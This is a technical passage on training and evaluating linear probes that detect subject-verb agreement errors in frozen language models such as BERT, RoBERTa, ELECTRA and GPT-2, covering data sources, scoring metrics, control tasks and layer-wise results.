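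Templates make this balance possible. Marvin and Linzen filled each template with every combination of words from short lists, and used separate templates for nouns naming people and nouns naming things to avoid sentences like "The apple laughs". They preferred templates to searching real text because difficult constructions are rare there, automatic parsers often misanalyse them, and other differences between sentences are hard to control.

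Because the templates generate every combination, those with more slots produce far more sentences. Object relative clauses account for about 71% of the agreement sentences and simple agreement for about 0.1%. A score pooled over all the sentences therefore mostly reflects performance on object relative clauses, so separate results for each construction are more informative.

### Natural and synthetic errors

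Learner essays contain natural errors, which people made while trying to write correctly. Correcting them is expensive, but the corpora are free for non-commercial use from the University of Cambridge's *Building Educational Applications 2019 Shared Task* (2019) page. Because corrections are partly a matter of opinion, Bryant and colleagues had their test essays annotated five times to allow for alternatives, but the training essays have only one set of corrections. If an annotator overlooked a wrong verb in a training essay, the probe learns it as correct.

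Wikipedia edits cost much less, but nobody checked that each one corrects a mistake. Editors also rewrite sentences, change facts and vandalise pages. Someone who changes "the band are" to "the band is" may be replacing correct British English with American English, and the filter would still count "are" as an error.

The alternative is to damage correct sentences, which can easily produce any number of synthetic errors. The crudest methods insert, delete or shuffle words at random. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used all three to train a sentence-level probe, but about 6% of their damaged sentences were still acceptable.

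These methods are less suitable for a probe that labels words. An inserted word can be labelled "error", as "fringe" would be in their example "She bursts into tears fringe and walks away". But a deleted word leaves nothing to label, and in a shuffled sentence it is often unclear which words are misplaced.

Random damage also introduces surface cues. "Fringe" is very improbable after "tears", so a probe could learn to flag surprising words without using grammar. Such a probe might miss the error in "The farmer near the parents smile", where the wrong verb form is not very surprising. One safeguard, used in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, is to train on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones.

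Rule-based replacement gives more control. Issam and colleagues took transcripts of European Parliament debates and introduced one error per sentence where possible. For noun number, they used a parser or tagger to find the nouns, picked one and switched it between singular and plural. For articles and prepositions, they found a word by simple text matching and replaced it with another from the same class. In English they chose the replacement according to how often learners make each substitution, and in French they chose it at random.

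But a replacement does not always create an error. Changing "report" to "reports" in "We discussed the report" gives another correct sentence, but the changed noun still gets the label "error". In French, the article would usually reveal the change, since "le rapports" is wrong. For translation into Spanish, the best noun-number score was 0.48 on English sentences and 0.84 on French ones. Issam and colleagues attribute the gap to French articles and adjectives, which give the probe more information about the noun's number. Because English has fewer such cues, more of the English labels must be wrong, which could also explain part of the gap.

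Agreement errors suit rule-based replacement better. Replacing "smiles" with "smile" after a singular subject nearly always creates a real error, with rare exceptions such as "They insist that she smile". But a program that changes verbs at random spreads its errors evenly, whereas people make more of them after a misleading noun like "cabinets". The synthetic errors may therefore be easier to detect than natural ones.

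The natural distribution of errors is difficult to imitate. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) compares a synthetic corpus with a hand-corrected one. The overall mix of errors is similar, but word-form errors are much rarer in the synthetic corpus.

Programs can also learn from real errors how to make new ones. *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns* (2017) describes generators trained on the FCE. Adding their output to the original training data substantially improved error detection. In *Wronging a Right*, Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel (2018) generated errors with a neural network and asked a human annotator to pick out the synthetic sentences. The annotator scored at best 39 out of 100. *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too* (2024) reports training language models on between 9,000 and 33,000 human sentences with errors,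 after which the models generated up to a million more.

This work is meant to improve error detectors and correctors, which benefit from large amounts of varied data. A linear probe needs much less data, and certainty about each label matters more than variety. Davis and colleagues trained their probes on natural errors and tested them on template sentences. Because the training text contained no templates, the probes could not have learned the templates' quirks. The disadvantage is that the training and test text are very different.

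### Problems with the labels and the text

About 4% of the words in the training sentences are errors, so a probe that labelled every word "correct" would be about 96% accurate without finding any errors. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for this task. High accuracy with few or no flagged words is the sign of this problem.

A harder problem is deciding which word is wrong. "The moon emerge" and "The authors laughs" can each be repaired by changing either the verb or the noun. In learner essays, the annotator chooses which to change, often with help from the surrounding text. ERRANT records an agreement error if the annotator changes the verb and a noun-number error if the annotator changes the noun. Davis and colleagues' filter then repairs the noun-number error, along with all the other unwanted errors. The same three words could therefore enter the training data as an example of an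 agreement error or be corrected first, depending on what the annotator thought the learner meant.

The template sentences have no surrounding text, so labelling the verb as the error is a convention. It suits autoregressive models because the noun comes first, so only the verb's representation can reflect the mismatch. In a masked model, both representations could reflect it, and a probe that flagged "authors" would have detected a real mismatch. The scoring would still count this as a false alarm on the noun and a missed error on the verb.

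A researcher can check for this by measuring how often the probe flags subjects. Davis and colleagues found that their probes never flagged them. They suggest that the probes learned to flag only verbs, that the models represent the error differently in nouns and verbs, or both. The training labels alone might produce this result, since they always place an agreement error on the verb. The result is therefore not evidence that the models themselves represent the verb as the error.

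Differences in style between the training and test text can also lower a score. The training sentences average about 25 words and come from learner essays or an encyclopedia, while most of the test sentences have eight or nine words and are about farmers, senators and security guards. Style may be affecting the scores if a probe does well on new sentences from its own corpus but badly on the test sentences, or if probes trained on different corpora get different test scores. Davis and colleagues found that training on essays gave higher test scores than training on the encyclopedia for every model except GPT-2. They suggest that the essays may be closer in style to the test sentences, but they also take the gap as evidence that the models do not represent agreement errors consistently. Testing each probe on new sentences from both corpora would help to separate these explanations.

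Finally, the test sentences use only 13 verbs, and some of them are rare in the Wikipedia training data. Forms of "be" occur 946 times, but eight of the other verbs occur fewer than 30 times each. If a probe has learned about individual verbs and not about agreement, its mistakes should be concentrated on the rare ones.

Davis and colleagues tested this for BERT. They replaced all training sentences that contained a test verb other than "be" with the same number of other Wikipedia sentences. They then compared probes trained on this set with probes trained on sets that still included the test verbs, ignoring "be" in the scoring. They repeated the comparison with four and eight times as much training data. Removing the test verbs made little or no difference to the scores, which suggests that the probes did not depend heavily on having seen those verbs in training.

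This check covers only verbs missing from the probe's training data, and the test still uses just a dozen common ones. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) found that standard behavioural tests of agreement overestimate how systematically models apply the rule. Models scored up to 40% better on verbs to which they assigned a high probability in the context. A test set with 13 verbs is therefore limited evidence about verbs in general, even with a quarter of a million sentences.

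## Training the probe, scoring it and adding controls

Once the sentences have labels, training a GED probe takes little computation. Davis and colleagues ran each sentence through a frozen model and saved every word's representation at each of the 12 layers. For words split into several tokens, they saved only the last token's representation. This choice matters for GPT-2 because, if the model splits "smiles" into "smile" and "s", the representation of "smile" cannot reflect the "s" after it.

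They then trained a separate linear probe for each layer. The standard linear probe is a logistic classifier, which converts a representation *h* into a probability that the word is an error:

p(error) = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of 768 weights, one for each number in the representation, and *b* is a single number that raises or lowers all the probabilities. The probe flags a word if the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens when *w* · *h* + *b* is above zero. The probe uses the same 769 numbers for every word in every sentence, whatever the verb or topic.

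Training looks for the values of *w* and *b* that minimise a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/*N*) · Σ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

The sum runs over the *N* words in the training data. *p*ᵢ is the probability the probe gives that word *i* is an error, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the word is an error and 0 if it is correct. Confident mistakes add the most to the sum. With natural logarithms, a wrong verb adds 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1. Wang and colleagues added a penalty, α‖*w*‖², which discourages large weights that fit chance patterns in the training data. They tried eight values of α for each layer and used held-out sentences to choose both the value and the layer.

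Davis and colleagues trained each probe for at most 50 epochs (passes through the training sentences) and stopped early if its validation results had not improved for 10 epochs. The validation sentences came from the same corpus as the training sentences, so the test templates had no influence on when training stopped. Besides BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and GPT-2, they probed XLNet, an autoregressive model that they ran once with context from the left only and once with context from both sides. Six model settings, 12 layers and six training sets make 432 probes. Their headline score for each model is its best layer's score on the test sentences, which slightly favours layers that scored well by chance, but they also list the scores for every layer.

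### Why the model stays frozen

Fine-tuning a language model usually gives a much better error detector than keeping it frozen. In *Exploring the Capacity of a Large-scale Masked Language Model*, Nagata, Kimura and Hanawa (2022) trained three detectors on learner essays with all types of error labelled: a fine-tuned BERT, a frozen BERT with only an output layer trained, and an LSTM network that did not use BERT. The fine-tuned BERT needed only 5–10% of the training sentences to match the LSTM trained on all of them. They write that the frozen version "does not perform well at all".

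Nagata and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on tiny sets of synthetic errors. After training on eight examples of errors like "In the restaurant serves good food", it found more than half of such errors in new sentences, and 80% of the words it flagged were actual errors. After training on errors such as "discuss about", it could flag "visited in Atlanta", although none of the training errors used the verb "visit". They conclude that BERT already has the relevant knowledge and that fine-tuning turns it into rules for detecting errors.

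That is plausible, since a model cannot learn much grammar from eight sentences. But fine-tuning changes the model's representations, so these results cannot show that the original representations already marked the errors.

A probe for agreement alone could still work even though the frozen version failed, because it has less to learn. Nagata and colleagues used only BERT's final layer, and a single linear rule had to cover spelling, articles, prepositions and every other error that annotators mark. They attribute the failure to the output layer having too few trainable parameters to learn rules for so many kinds of error.

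### Precision, recall and the verb-only baseline

Scoring begins with two fractions. Precision is the share of flagged words that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that the probe flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An equivalent and often easier formula is twice the number of errors found, divided by the sum of the number of flagged words and the number of wrong words.

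Research on error detection for language learners normally uses F0.5 instead:

F0.5 = 1.25 · precision · recall / (0.25 · precision + recall)

This gives more weight to precision, because telling learners that a correct word is wrong can do more harm than missing an error. Davis and colleagues used F1 for their probes, which don't give feedback to learners.

An F1 score means little without a floor to compare it with. Davis and colleagues use the verb-only baseline, which flags every verb. Take a minimal pair in which each sentence has *n* verbs. The baseline flags 2*n* verbs, and exactly one of them is wrong. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/(2*n*), which gives

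F1 = 2 / (2*n* + 1)

| Verbs per sentence | Example | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The farmer near the parents smiles / smile. | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | The farmer that the parents love swims / swim. | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | The manager writes in a journal […] and likes / like to watch television shows. | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Davis and colleagues report the last value as 0.30. The baseline scores 0.43 over the whole test set, which is close to the two-verb value because most test sentences have two verbs.

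Flagging everything is the right baseline for F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier with no information, which gives every item the same score, gets its highest expected F1 by flagging all of them. Flagging half the verbs at random in one-verb sentences would score only about 0.50. A probe can therefore score below the baseline and still have some information about agreement.

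The baseline is less reliable for sentences with two verbs. A probe that always flagged the main verb would score 0.67 on "The farmer that the parents love swims / swim", well above 0.40, without using any information about agreement. It would score 0 on "The farmer that the parents love / loves swims", where the error is in the other verb, and 0.33 on the two constructions together. So a high score on one of these constructions is convincing only if the probe also does well on the other.

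### Two probes with misleading scores

On a test with 10 wrong verbs and 10 correct ones, one probe might flag six of the wrong verbs and two of the correct ones. Another might give every wrong verb a higher error probability than every correct verb, but flag only one verb because only that verb's probability exceeds 0.5.

| | Flag all verbs | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 50% | 70% | 55% |
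| Precision | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| F0.5 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.48 to 0.92 | 1.00 |

The first probe has the same F1 as the baseline, although it labels 70% of the verbs correctly and the baseline only 50%. Its F0.5 would be higher than the baseline's, because its precision is higher. The second probe has by far the lowest F1, but its F1 would be 1 with any threshold between the highest error probability it gives a correct verb and the lowest it gives a wrong one.

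The AUC shows this because it depends only on the ranking. Pairing each wrong verb with each correct verb among these 20 gives 100 pairs, and the AUC is the share in which the wrong verb has the higher error probability, with ties counting as half. The second probe orders all 100 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. For the first probe, the flags alone give the order of only 56 pairs, 48 correctly and eight incorrectly, so its AUC could be anything from 0.48 to 0.92.

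The AUC for a GED probe should cover only verbs, because a classifier can score well across all words just by recognizing verbs. For example, "The farmer near the parents smiles" and its ungrammatical partner, "The farmer near the parents smile", contain 12 words in total, and only "smile" is wrong. A classifier that gave both verbs the same high score and all other words a low one would rank "smile" above 10 of the 11 correct words and tie it with "smiles". Its AUC would be 0.95, although it could not distinguish "smile" from "smiles".

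The threshold can easily be wrong when the training and test texts differ in how often verbs are wrong. A training sentence of 25 words usually has several verbs but only one error, whereas half the verbs are wrong in the one-verb test sentences. If one training verb in four is wrong, the odds of an error are 1 to 3 in training but even in the test, so the probe's odds for each test verb are a third of what they should be. A verb that should get a probability of 0.6 gets 0.33, and the probe doesn't flag it.

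Even without such a mismatch, 0.5 is rarely the best threshold for F1. According to *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, the best threshold is never above 0.5, and it falls as the best achievable F1 falls. In *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015), the best classifier on an artificial dataset reached an F1 of 58.0% with its default threshold, when the highest possible was 67.5%. Tuning the threshold brought two of the classifiers up to that maximum, but not logistic regression, because the true boundary between the classes was too far from a straight line. A researcher should tune the threshold on validation sentences, because tuning it on the test sentences would inflate the score.

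Davis and colleagues report F1 but not AUC. When a model's probes score near the baseline, we can't tell from their results alone whether the representation contains no information about errors or whether it supports a usable ranking but the threshold is badly placed.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A high score can also be misleading, because a probe with enough capacity can memorise which words go with which labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to tag words with one of 45 parts of speech, using representations from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.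 They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes with a hidden layer are small neural networks. The larger one gains only 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task, and it memorises random tags so well that even that gain may come from its extra capacity. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably make them more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better.

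Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with tagging. If so, accuracy alone would give the wrong impression of which layer represents parts of speech better.

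The agreement test partly guards against a probe memorising words. In the one-verb sentences, "smile" is wrong as often as it is right, so a probe that gave each verb form a fixed label could not beat the baseline of 0.67. The more serious risk is a shortcut that uses context, such as agreement with the nearest noun. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is too strong, because a probe relying on the nearest noun could also be highly selective.

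Researchers can design control labels to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such controls to check whether probes relied on a hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that position alone could not explain why a real probe did better. All 50 main probes had a higher AUC than this control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average. For agreement, researchers could shuffle the labels among sentences with the same verb form and the same nearest noun.

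*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the logic of control tasks. It tested a prompt-based probing method that other evidence suggested was highly selective. Yet the method reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared. The random tags depend on the identity of the word, which the representation contains, so the representation accounts for part of the success on them. Hewitt and Liang's reasoning assumes that all of it comes from the probe. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning sign but not an exact measure of how much a probe has learned by itself.

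A simpler control is to shuffle all the training labels and retrain the probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) did this for probes of correctness in medical question answering. With real labels their AUC was 0.71–0.77, and with shuffled labels it averaged 0.49 over all layers. For one model and style of text, however, the best layer reached 0.62 with shuffled labels, so reporting only the best of many layers can be misleading. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* counts its sentence-level probes as successful only if they beat probes trained on shuffled labels significantly and by at least five percentage points.

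Shuffling the labels rules out lucky fits and some faults in the procedure, such as choosing the best of many noisy results. It doesn't rule out shortcuts. Shuffling breaks the labels' links to both agreement and the nearest noun, so a probe that relies on either can beat the shuffled control.

### Untrained models and words without context

Other controls keep the real labels and change the representations. One replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. An untrained network still mixes information from different words, so "farmer" can influence the representation of "smile" even though the network has learned nothing about English.

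Untrained networks do surprisingly well on easy tasks. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) found that probes could tag parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one. The trained networks did clearly better only when the probes had less training data. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network, nearly matching its accuracy on ELMo's second layer. The gap was larger when the probe had to find which word each word depends on grammatically, with 79.9% for the untrained network and 89.7% for ELMo's first layer. Training the model seems to matter more for tasks that depend more on sentence structure.

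Researchers can also remove context by giving the probe a fixed vector for each word. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a collection of such vectors. They measured how many bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained after the probe received the word's vector. In English, the uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and to 0.23 with BERT. In six of the 11 languages they studied, BERT did no better than fastText. Most words have a usual part of speech, so part-of-speech tagging is a weak test of how a model uses context.

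Agreement is a better test in this respect. A fixed vector for "smile" is the same after "farmer" and "farmers", so the probe must make the same prediction both times. In one-verb sentences, the probe can't beat the verb-only baseline, so this control is largely redundant there.

### Measuring how hard the labels are to learn

Two probes can reach the same accuracy although one needed far more data or a far more complicated rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring this effort. They imagine a sender who has the representations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If both sides already share a good probe, this number is small:

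bits = −Σ log₂ p(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)

This is the cross-entropy loss, apart from the units and the averaging. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the score also has to include the bits needed to convey it. In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block takes log₂ *K* bits per label, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode and decode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far before each later block, until all the labels have been sent.

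Suppose 1,000 verbs are each labelled correct or wrong. Without a probe, encoding the labels takes 1,000 bits. If a probe guesses on the first 100 verbs and then gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the remaining 900 labels take 0.15 bits each and the total is 237 bits. If another probe guesses on the first 500 and then reaches 0.9, the total is 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first found a regularity that was much easier to learn.

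Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which charges directly for the probe's weights:

bits = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over possible weights that both sides agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far training had to move the distribution from α, so it is smaller for simple rules. The second is the expected code length of the labels for weights drawn from β.

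Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real and random tags, using a large probe on ELMo's bottom layer, where representations do not yet depend on context. Accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The online code was also longer for the random tags (302 kilobits, against 173 for the real ones), which correctly marks them as the harder task. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times, and code length never did. Code length also separated trained from untrained models more clearly. In a second set of tagging experiments, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the untrained one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

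In GED, only about 4% of the words in the training sentences are errors, so a probe that gave every word a 0.04 probability of being an error would already shorten the code from 1 bit per word to 0.24. A fair comparison would start from that figure or use only the verbs. A short code also doesn't show which regularity the probe found, because an easy shortcut would compress the labels well too.

### Should a probe be simple?

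Many researchers prefer simple probes, on the grounds that a complex one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues reject this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation *R* and a property *T*, which is how much knowing *R* reduces the uncertainty about *T*:

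I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

H(*T*) is the uncertainty about *T* before seeing the representation *R*, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's cross-entropy can never be lower than the true H(*T* | *R*), so subtracting the cross-entropy from H(*T*) gives a lower limit on the information *R* carries about *T*. A better probe gives a tighter limit, so on this view one should always use the best probe available, however complex. Proponents of this view also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

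Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by their argument, a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT if BERT never produces the same vector for two different contexts. One could then, in principle, recover the whole sentence from BERT's representations, so the representations would contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. They conclude that research should turn to how easily a probe can extract the information, although they do not offer a way to measure this.

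Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, recommend reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity together. They argue that judging by accuracy alone turns probing into ordinary engineering, while judging by simplicity alone favours "one-hot" vectors, which use a single 1 among zeros to record only which word they stand for. They look for probes that no other probe beats on both measures. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe can memorise shuffled labels. They also recommend harder tasks, because the advantage of context was much clearer when probes had to work out the grammatical structure of whole sentences.

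For agreement, the choice of probe determines what the test measures. Suppose a verb's representation contains two numbers: *s*, which is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and *v*, which is 1 for a singular verb form and −1 for a plural one. Together they determine whether the verb is wrong, but no linear probe can use them to detect errors. A linear probe computes the score *a* · *s* + *c* · *v* + *b*. The scores of the two errors, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), add up to 2*b*, and so do the scores of the two correct combinations, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). To tell them apart, the probe would have to give both errors positive scores and both correct combinations negative ones, so 2*b* would have to be both positive and negative.

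A probe with a small hidden layer could solve this problem, but it would be doing the comparison itself. A linear probe succeeds only if the representation already reflects the mismatch, so it is the better choice for testing whether the model marks the error. It can fail even when the verb's representation holds the facts needed to find the error, and a more complex probe is better suited to testing for those facts.

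An untrained network also combines its inputs nonlinearly and might produce a trace of the mismatch by accident. Researchers using a linear probe therefore still need the untrained-model control before they can attribute the result to what the model learned.

### The controls in the agreement study

Davis and colleagues compared their probes with the verb-only baseline and trained them on two kinds of text. They also drew five Wikipedia samples and tested whether the results held for verbs missing from the training data. When they ran the BERT and ELECTRA probes on the other error types in the learner corpus, the mean F1 was only 0.04. This suggests the probes had not learned to flag mistakes in general, although probes that flag only verbs would miss most other errors anyway.

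They did not report a control task, an untrained model, shuffled labels or a description length. Their comparison of models partly makes up for this. The same linear probes, trained on the same sentences, stayed near the baseline for GPT-2 and for BERT's early layers. If the probe could learn agreement by itself, or if any mixture of the words in a sentence were enough, these representations should have produced high scores too. An untrained copy of BERT would still be a more direct test, because GPT-2 differs from BERT in its training text and the context it can use, as well as in what it has learned.

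## What the probe found for subject-verb agreement in five models

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) included error detection among seventeen probing tasks. They trained linear probes on frozen language models and tested the probes on the FCE exam answers, counting every kind of mistake that annotators had corrected. They reasoned that a model trained on mostly grammatical text might represent ungrammatical words as anomalies. The table gives the score out of 100 for each model's best layer.

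| Representations | Context | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe (fixed word vectors) | None | 14.9 |
| ELMo, original version | Both sides | 29.4 |
| ELMo, transformer version | Both sides | 30.8 |
| OpenAI transformer (predecessor of GPT-2) | Left only | 33.1 |
| BERT, 12 layers | Both sides | 43.3 |
| BERT, 24 layers | Both sides | 46.5 |

Both versions of BERT beat the best earlier system designed for error detection, which scored 39.8 without a pretrained model. The OpenAI transformer did better than ELMo, although it can use only the words to the left and did worse than ELMo on average across the tasks. A left-to-right model can therefore represent a fair amount of information about errors, at least when all error types are counted together.

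Liu and colleagues also tried larger probes on the original ELMo. Adding a hidden layer of 1,024 units raised the score from 29 to 47, and they concluded that the linear probe had lacked the capacity to extract the information. They did not try the larger probe on GloVe, so some of the gain may come from memorising words that learners often get wrong. Still, a low score from a linear probe is poor evidence that the information is missing.

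These scores say little about syntax, because the errors include spelling, punctuation and word choice. Davis and colleagues narrowed the task to agreement.

### Scores for the five models

The five models in the 2022 study date from 2018 to 2020, and all are small versions with 12 layers. The results can't be carried over to today's much larger models. The table gives the best F1 on the template sentences, with the layer in brackets. The Wikipedia scores are means over five training samples, with standard deviations.

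| Model | Trained on learner essays | Trained on Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.95 (9) | 0.89 ± 0.02 (10) |
| BERT | 0.89 (12) | 0.73 ± 0.03 (12) |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 (5) | 0.70 ± 0.04 (5) |
| XLNet, context from both sides | 0.59 (6) | 0.51 ± 0.01 (6) |
| XLNet, context from the left | 0.48 (3) | 0.43 ± 0.02 (3) |
| GPT-2 | 0.45 (6) | 0.48 ± 0.02 (6) |
| Verb-only baseline | 0.43 | 0.43 |

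ELECTRA's lead is unsurprising because it learned by spotting replaced words. Yuan, Taslimipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Class Grammatical Error Detection for Correction*, had already built a state-of-the-art error detector on it. ELECTRA's scores are most useful as a check on the method, because they show that 1,936 training sentences are enough for a linear probe to find agreement errors in a very different kind of text, provided the representations mark those errors clearly.

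BERT's 0.89 is the more interesting result, because BERT was trained almost entirely to predict words. Davis and colleagues conclude that the masked models, BERT and RoBERTa, linearly encode information for detecting agreement errors, while the autoregressive models perform about as well as the baseline.

A rule that compares each verb with the nearest noun before it would easily beat the verb-only baseline. Given the mix of constructions in the test, the rule would find about 69% of the errors, about half of its flags would be false alarms, and its F1 would be about 0.58. ELECTRA, BERT and RoBERTa all beat that with either training set, so their probes must rely on something better than the nearest noun. XLNet's F1 of 0.59 is well above the verb-only baseline but about the same as the rule's.

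### Where the information appears

The best layer differs a good deal between models. The table shows F1 at selected layers for the probes trained on learner essays.

| Layer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| BERT | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
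| XLNet, both sides | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| XLNet, left | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

In BERT and ELECTRA, scores stay near the baseline for the first five layers and climb steeply from about layer 7. RoBERTa's scores are already well above the baseline at layer 3 and peak at layer 5. Davis and colleagues link BERT's pattern to earlier work in which erasing number information from nouns harmed agreement only up to layer 8. By then, the subject's number may have reached the verb's representation, where a probe can detect a mismatch. If so, the transfer happens earlier in RoBERTa, perhaps because its training was more thorough.

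The training task doesn't seem to determine the pattern. BERT and ELECTRA were trained on different tasks but have similar curves, while BERT and RoBERTa were both trained to predict masked words but have different curves.

Yin, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, had found much the same difference between BERT and RoBERTa by another method. They introduced agreement errors into half of a set of 10,000 newswire sentences. On each frozen layer, they trained a classifier that uses a weighted average of all the words' representations to classify the sentence as a whole. The training labels did not mark the wrong verb. To test whether the classifier had located it anyway, they checked whether it was one of the two words with the largest weights.

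For BERT, this was true in 54–72% of cases up to layer 9 and in more than 90% from layer 10 on. For RoBERTa, it was true in 94–96% of cases from layer 3 on. The measure is somewhat erratic (RoBERTa scored 94% at layer 1 and 61% at layer 2), but two quite different methods both indicate that the error becomes easy to locate in the late layers of BERT and the early layers of RoBERTa.

The classifier already classified 89% of whole sentences correctly at BERT's layer 3, where the agreement probe was no better than the baseline. Even the input vectors, which contain no context, gave 70%, so some of this success came from cues available before the model processes the sentence. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same kind of text, and could use traces of the error in words other than the verb. A baseline score at an early layer may therefore mean only that a linear probe trained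 on essays can't detect the error from the verb's representation alone. The layer could still contain useful information about agreement.

### Constructions, other errors and unseen verbs

Davis and colleagues also scored each construction separately. On simple sentences like "The author laughs", BERT and RoBERTa probes reached an F1 of at least 0.90, except for the BERT probes trained on Wikipedia. BERT also did well on most other constructions, especially at layer 12. RoBERTa's scores fell when a prepositional phrase or a subject relative clause separated the verb from its subject, and when the verb was inside an object relative clause.

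The last of these is odd, because in "The farmer that the parents love swims" the verb "love" comes right after its subject. The probe may have missed the error when "loves" replaced "love", or it may have found that error but also flagged the correct "swims", which comes after the misleading plural noun "parents". These mistakes call for different explanations, and F1 does not distinguish them. Separate scores for sentences where the two nouns match in number and sentences where they don't would help show which mistake the probe made.

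RoBERTa was less sensitive than BERT to the choice of training text. Its probes scored similarly whether trained on Wikipedia or on essays for simple agreement, reported clauses and agreement across object relative clauses, and the Wikipedia probes did better on subject relative clauses. BERT had a clear gap between the two in five of the six constructions that Davis and colleagues plotted. They suggest that RoBERTa may therefore encode agreement errors more robustly than BERT, but this robustness is only to changes in training text. BERT's scores varied less across constructions and were higher overall.

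On the other error types in the learner essays, the BERT and ELECTRA probes had a mean F1 of 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Since the probes flag only verbs, the informative comparison would be with other verb errors, such as a wrong tense. The small spread suggests that few of the scores on those errors were high.

The experiment with unseen verbs covered BERT's layers 6 to 12. Davis and colleagues used training sets of 1,936, 7,744 and 15,488 Wikipedia sentences, and drew five samples of each size with the test verbs and five without. In the smallest sets, including the verbs raised F1 by at most about 0.05, and only in layers 8 to 10. In the larger sets, it generally made no difference. All these common verbs had appeared many times in BERT's own training data, so the experiment did not test verbs that are rare for BERT.

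### Why the training text matters

Davis and colleagues take the gap between the two training sets as a sign that the models do not encode agreement errors consistently. For BERT, the gap is 0.16, several times the standard deviation across the Wikipedia samples. They also connect the gap to earlier claims that BERT's knowledge of agreement consists of heuristics instead of a robust rule.

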